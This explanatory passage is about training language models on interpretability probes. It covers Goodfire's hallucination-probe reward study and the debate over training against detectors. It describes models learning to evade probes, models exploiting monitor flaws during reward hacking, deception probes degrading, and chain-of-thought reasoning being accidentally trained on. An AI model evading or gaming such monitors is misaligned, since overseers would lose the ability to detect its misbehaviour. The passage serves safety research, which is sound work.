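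Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, is closer to blocking. People identify directions in a model's activations that represent unwanted concepts, and software removes those directions while the model trains. The method relies on people having understood each direction correctly. Goodfire names it as one of its inspirations, but Goodfire's warning is about deleting directions from the updates, not from the activations. Bhalla and colleagues say their own approach differs because it adjusts how much a concept contributes to the reward instead of removing the concept from the model. They add that earlier work of this kind mostly used small, artificial datasets with planted correlations, which are easier to separate than the entangled behaviors in Dolci.

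Goodfire lists several obstacles. Current techniques can shape only fairly simple behaviors. SAEs treat every concept as a straight direction, but networks represent some concepts in curved structures. The meaning of a model's components drifts during training, so a list of features accurate at the start can become outdated. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training examples, so nobody can read them in advance.

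The proposal would also move people further from decisions about training. Nobody can review a list of features for every text in a training run, so Goodfire imagines a language model that reads each list and decides what the trained model should learn, following a written constitution that people would approve. Many safety researchers object to training on interpretability signals at all, because a model could learn to satisfy the tools meant to check it. In response, Goodfire proposes training with one set of tools and testing with another, but it accepts that tools built on the same assumptions may miss the same problems.

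## A hallucination probe used as a reward

Goodfire has also trained a language model directly on an interpretability signal. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) started with Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter Google model that often hallucinates, meaning it states false things as fact. They rewarded the model for correcting or withdrawing these false claims, and the reward came from probes on the model's own activations. A learned concept therefore entered the objective, and the researchers could measure the effect.

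They chose this task because it is hard to reward in the usual way. Software can check a sum or run a program, but checking a claim about a court case takes a search and some judgment, which is too slow and expensive to repeat millions of times. If the model's activations already carry information about whether a claim is true, a probe can use it to judge the claim with little compute.

### Labels from a model that can search the web

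Gemma first answered each of about 21,000 questions four times, on subjects such as law, medicine and biography. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out every checkable claim in the answers and looked it up on the web. It did this twice for each claim, and the researchers kept a verdict only if both checks agreed. Of roughly 5 million claims, Gemini found 65 percent true and 23 percent false or unfounded, and left the rest undecided.

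The researchers then showed Gemma each false claim, told it that a grader had flagged the claim, and asked it to keep, correct or retract it. Gemma kept 39 percent of the claims, tried to correct 48 percent and retracted 13 percent. Gemini graded these responses too. Only 15 percent of the corrections fixed the error, while 69 percent of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

With these labels, the researchers trained four probes:

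1. The localization probe finds the stretches of text that make a checkable claim.
2. The classification probe estimates the probability that a claim is false.
3. The correction probe estimates the probability that a correction fixed the error without adding another.
4. The retraction probe estimates the probability that a retraction withdrew the right claim.

The first two form a monitor that selects the claims Gemma has to reconsider. The other two provide the reward, so the concept in the objective is closer to "this response deals with the error" than to "this claim is false".

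### A reward read from a frozen copy

During training, Gemma wrote 32 responses to each claim that the monitor flagged. Let *p* be the probability of success according to the correction or retraction probe. A response that was readable, specific and on topic, in the judgment of the original Gemma, earned

*r* = *p* for a correction

*r* = 0.65(*p* − *λ*) for a retraction

Unreadable responses lost 0.2 points and vague ones scored zero. Retractions are easier to write than corrections, so the researchers gave them fewer points, and *λ* rose whenever retractions exceeded 40 percent of the responses. Training then made the higher-scoring responses to each claim more likely, with a small penalty for moving away from a reference model. The reference model was the original Gemma for the first 192 training steps and the partly trained model after that.

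The software limited the probe's score to between 0.1 and 0.95 to reduce noise. The upper limit also meant that raising a score from 0.95 to 0.99 did not increase Gemma's reward, so training pushed Gemma less toward edge cases.

The software passed each response through a frozen copy of the original Gemma and applied the probes to the copy's activations. Changes to the activations of the Gemma being trained could not affect the copy, so training could raise the score only by changing what Gemma wrote. Bhalla and colleagues had frozen their scoring model for the same reason, but they scored a fixed set of responses. Gemma kept writing new ones, almost 12 million over 360 training steps, compared with about 630,000 graded responses in the reward probes' training data. Freezing the copy keeps the probes from changing, but they may still be wrong about kinds of text that were not in their training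 data.

### What the researchers checked before training

Prasad and colleagues selected probes mainly by ranking accuracy, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The classification probe reached 0.94, where guessing would give 0.5. They also checked calibration. If a probe is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the claims it scores at 0.8 are false. Finally, they plotted the scores across sample texts and looked for inconsistencies.

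All three checks test what the concept responds to on ordinary inputs, which is the first of the four questions an inspector has to settle. The validation examples came from the same question collection, model and grader as the training examples, so they reveal little about unfamiliar inputs. Good calibration on ordinary responses also doesn't establish that a score of 0.95 will still mean a 95 percent probability once training has rewarded responses for scoring 0.95.

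The paper also shows attention maps, which mark the words that a reward probe weighs most heavily. For successful corrections, these were mainly the names in the claim and the words that relate them. For one failed correction, the probe gave more weight to punctuation. Like a saliency map, an attention map shows which words the probe weighs but not what it computes from them. Because these maps come from the trained model's answers, they are weak evidence on the fourth question, whether the concept kept its meaning during training, and were not grounds for admitting the probe.

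None of the checks addressed the third question, how the concept would affect the objective, though this can matter a great deal. In a student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles and found that a simple probe could identify its correct solutions almost perfectly. When they added the probe's score to the reward, the model's performance collapsed, even though the probe would have passed a check on ranking accuracy more easily than the hallucination probes did.

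In a more informative test from the same paper, the researchers had the original Gemma write up to 256 responses to each flagged claim, then chose one using either the reward probes or Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. In both cases, a majority vote first decided whether to keep, correct or retract the claim. The table, calculated from the paper's results, gives the share of false claims that the chosen response corrected or properly retracted.

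| Responses per claim | Chosen by the probes | Chosen by Gemma's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 8 | 26% | 21% |
| 32 | 31% | 22% |
| 256 | 34% | 22% |

This is close to the search for high scorers that inspectors need. The success rate kept rising as the search grew, though ever more slowly. It would have fallen if the probes had been giving their highest scores to bad responses. About two thirds of the claims still went uncorrected. The table also shows why the researchers wanted a probe. Gemma's activations contained information about its responses that its own ratings did not reflect. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's ratings made the model hallucinate more.

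### From 17.5 false claims to 7.4

After training, the researchers tested the model on 999 new questions. The monitor checked each answer as the model wrote it. When the monitor flagged a claim, the model wrote 32 responses, the software inserted the best one after the claim, and the model continued from there. Together, these steps reduced hallucinations by 58 percent. The table breaks down this reduction, using averages over three runs.

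| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model without inserted responses | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained model with responses inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 |
| The same, after counting what the responses repaired and spoiled | 7.4 | 13 |

Only the first 10 points come from a change in what the model claims when nothing interrupts it. The largest part, 35 points, arises because the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of an answer after correcting itself. Much of this effect does not depend on the reward, since Goodfire reports in a blog post about the work that inserting responses from the untrained model already gives 24.9 points of this kind. Overall, using the same monitor with the untrained model reduced hallucinations by about 31 percent, so training on the reward and choosing the best of 32 responses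 together added about 27 points.

Simpler training on the same data worked less well. When the researchers trained Gemma to imitate responses from the reward probes' datasets, the total reduction was 39 percent, in a single run. Without inserted responses, the model trained this way made as many false claims as the original.

The last 13 points depend on what counts as a repair. Of the false claims that the monitor caught, the model corrected 22 percent, properly retracted 36 percent, and mishandled the other 42 percent. A retraction leaves the false claim in the text and adds a warning that it may be wrong. In one example, the model wrote that the European Commission had blocked a merger between Siemens and Alstom in 2005. It then added that it was not aware of such a case in 2005 and that the reader should check the source. Gemini graded this as a success, although the model never gave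 the correct year, 2019.

The monitor's precision was 0.85, meaning 85 percent of the claims it flagged were false. Its recall was 0.56, so it missed 44 percent of the false claims. Both figures are for a threshold of 0.7, which the researchers did not tune for the test. A lower threshold would catch more false claims but also flag more true ones.

The monitor mistakenly flagged about one true claim per answer. Gemma stood by 37 percent of these claims before training and practically none afterward. Training rewarded only corrections and retractions, and the two probes behind the reward had been trained only on responses to false claims, so the model had no incentive to defend a true one. The 58 percent figure already includes this damage, because it counts every true claim the model abandoned as a new error. An inspector could have foreseen the problem by asking how the concept would work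 within the objective, but not by checking the probes' ranking accuracy.

### Cost and other side effects

For the first 300 training steps, the researchers spent $3,818 on computing the reward. Had they used Gemini instead, the web searches alone would have cost

32,768 responses × 300 steps × $0.035 = $344,064

or about 90 times as much. This leaves out the labels needed to train the probes. Gemini checked about 5 million claims in batches of ten, twice over, and graded about 660,000 responses. At the same price per request, that comes to roughly $58,000, which would reduce the advantage to between five and six times. However, the developers pay for the labels only once, and can use the probes for longer training runs and in the finished system.

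The researchers looked for several side effects of training:

- **Other abilities.** On nine of ten standard tests, the score changed by no more than one point. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it fell from 69.2 to 67.2.
- **Saying less.** A model can avoid false claims by making fewer claims. The trained model made 63.4 per answer and the original 63.6.
- **Worse answers.** In blind comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer for 508 of 999 questions.

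These results are for answers without inserted responses. When responses were inserted, the number of claims fell to about 59, and about 3 percent of answers went off course. Asked about the court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model first corrected a detail, later wrote that it had never heard of the case, and then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

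For nearly all of these measurements, Gemini both labeled the training data and graded the results, using the same prompts and search tools. If Gemini wrongly rejects a certain kind of claim, the probes learn to reject it, the model learns to withdraw it, and the evaluation counts that as an improvement. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that most of their labels agree with one another by construction. To guard against this, they checked more than 500 random examples by hand, repeating the searches, but do not report how many errors they found. Even if they found no errors in 500 examples, the true error rate could still be 0.6 percent. Goodfire has published a viewer that lets anyone read selected answers from before and after training, with the detected hallucinations highlighted.

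### Whether the probes still worked afterwards

The researchers tested the reward probes again after training. The trained model wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim, and the probes chose one based on the activations of either the frozen copy or the trained model. With either model's activations, the probes succeeded on 55 percent of the false claims that the monitor had caught. The probes therefore worked equally well on a model that had trained on their scores, so developers don't need to run the frozen copy in the finished system.

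This result is encouraging, but the test could not have revealed a moderate decline. A single response from the trained model already succeeded 52 percent of the time, so even choosing at random might have come close to 55 percent. Before training, using the probes to choose among 32 responses had raised the success rate from 17 to 31 percent. A smaller gain after training is natural, because the model had already learned to write the kind of response that the probes rate highly, but it also means the probes can do little to find the remaining failures.

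The monitor gives clearer evidence. Without inserted responses, it detected 62 percent of the original model's false claims and 61 percent of the trained model's, although training had changed the activations it used in the second case. Its score was never part of the reward, so this shows that a related probe still worked after training, not that a probe would keep working if its own score were the reward.

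Goodfire concludes that changing behavior was far easier for the model than changing its representations, and calls the result "only a first data point". The paper acknowledges that longer training might give a different result. The study is also only a single case of inspecting probes before using them in a reward. The researchers approved these probes and the results were mostly good, but they did not test whether the same checks would have rejected a deliberately bad probe.

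### The argument over training on a detector

A model may learn to satisfy a probe without adopting the behavior its developers intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly favors better thoughts and partly favors thoughts that are harder to detect. In his words, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) turned this into a rule that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on how the model produced it or on the tools they use to find that out. Developers use those tools to detect misbehavior, and he expects training on them to destroy that ability where it is needed most.

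Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends research on such training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a post from April 2026, quotes his argument that all training pushes a model toward an imperfect proxy for good behavior. He sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid it on activations, since the answer depends on facts nobody has established yet. Some goals, such as acting well for the right reasons, may also be much easier to specify using a model's internals than its outputs.

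Bronson Schoen replied that developers who train on outputs can still look at the activations to see whether the improvement is real. If they train on the activations and the bad behavior disappears, they may have nothing left to check it with. He also expects companies to adopt any useful method until somebody proves that it does harm, which he thinks puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answered that if one kind of probe stops working, another may still work, so a single experiment can't use up activations as a way of checking models. He also thinks interpretability has so far proved its practical importance mainly in probes that detect misuse.

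Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models, and thinks that straightforward training on interpretability tools is almost certainly a very bad idea for them. But *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that the danger depends on whether training can alter the beliefs being read. Byrnes gives compassion as an example. A person feels bad on learning that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward must respond to a belief. He thinks this mostly works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. The reward changes what the person wants, but she forms her beliefs from what she sees and hears, so the reward doesn't directly reshape the beliefs that trigger it.

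A few days later, he added a footnote calling this oversimplified. Even if the reward cannot create new beliefs or plans, it can still strengthen an existing plan that the detector misses. He still thinks such a design is much less obviously doomed than the usual one and deserves study.

The frozen copy partly meets Byrnes's condition, because training cannot alter the network that the probe reads. But the copy does not give the model in training separate beliefs and desires, and Byrnes did not intend his defense to cover language models.

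### The posts of spring and summer 2026

In March, a writer who posts as williawa went further than Nanda and predicted that successful alignment methods would probably include probes in the reward. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* argues that training on outputs is weak because a model with bad motives can produce good outputs too, and that an accurate probe is a fairly safe reward. Suppose the model makes 32 attempts at a task and the probe approves 16. If the probe is accurate, nearly all 16 are good, so training mostly reinforces good behavior. The post ranks the frozen copy as safer than an ordinary probe in the reward, and Byrnes's separation of beliefs from desires as safer still.

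The argument is strongest early in training, when the attempts still resemble those on which developers measured the probe's accuracy and selection has not yet favored attempts that benefit from its rare errors. The author concedes that the argument probably fails for a superintelligent system that is trying to defeat the probe.

Experiments suggest that the quality of the detector matters greatly. The April post describes work by FAR.AI, a safety research organization, which used lie detectors to help decide which answers to reward. Models trained with detectors that caught fewer than about 70 percent of lies lied more than 85 percent of the time. Models lied less than 25 percent of the time when the detectors caught more than about 80 percent of lies, or when a strong penalty kept the models close to an honest starting point. Inspectors could measure a detector's hit rate before approving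 it for use in an objective, though the rate required will depend on the task. In *Steering RL Training*, penalties based on monitors reduced reward hacking in coding tasks, but models sometimes learned to exploit a monitor's flaws.

In July, Goodfire announced that it had reproduced its hallucination result on Silico, its platform for training models, and critics accused it of using the forbidden technique. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* reviews the evidence in response and suggests that the method worked because honest behavior is easy to learn in this task, where the model only has to state what it knows and otherwise admit ignorance. In another experiment, researchers rewarded models for the behavior that a probe was supposed to catch, and the models learned to evade the probe. By this reasoning, a satisfaction detector would be a safer reward for a support agent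 that can fix most faults than for one that can fix few.

The review also describes a coding experiment in which the ranking accuracy of deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66 during training, although no probe was part of the reward. A new probe trained on the coding task worked perfectly. Inspectors would therefore have to recheck an approved probe after any substantial training, even if nobody had used it as a target.

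### Keeping some tools in reserve

Both sides accept that developers need some way to check a model that is unaffected by the model's training. The July review would let developers train on a measure of good behavior, including one based on activations, provided that they keep other measures whose errors are unrelated to it. The April post likewise proposes splitting the available measures between training and evaluation.

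It cites a calculation by Matt MacDermott that shows what is at stake. Suppose that 90 percent of a company's ideas for training a model would produce a misaligned one, meaning one that pursues the wrong goals. The company has a test that 90 percent of aligned models pass and 90 percent of misaligned models fail. If it trains models to pass the test and passing is easy to learn without becoming aligned, the test makes no difference, and a finished model has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If it instead uses the test only to discard finished models, the chance that a model which passes is aligned is

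(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50 percent

The example assumes the worst case for training on the test, and Prasad and colleagues' results suggest that the outcome can be better. It still explains why a detector can be more useful as a final check than as a reward. It also assumes that the company tries its ideas independently. If engineers adjust each attempt based on how the last one failed, they are gradually training on the test themselves.

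A reserve gives more protection the more it differs from the reward. The hallucination monitor was not part of the reward, but it was trained on the same grader's verdicts and on activations from the same layers as the reward probes, so it could easily share their mistakes. Gemini's final grades had the same problem. The most independent check was the one people did by hand. Nanda points out that developers who train on a fixed probe can probably fit a new one afterwards and use it for evaluation. He worries more about methods that keep refitting the probe during training, because they may leave the model hard to probe at all.

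Keeping a tool out of training also takes discipline. Many developers try not to train on a model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes out before answering, so that they can check it for signs of trouble. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that errors at Anthropic exposed this reasoning to the training signal in several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that one error went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that the faulty grader scored 1.5 percent of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and warns that the reasoning could become harder for people to monitor in some narrow way even if the average monitoring score did not change. If the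 support company held back a second satisfaction detector for its final check, it would also need to verify that the detector's scores had never reached the training code.
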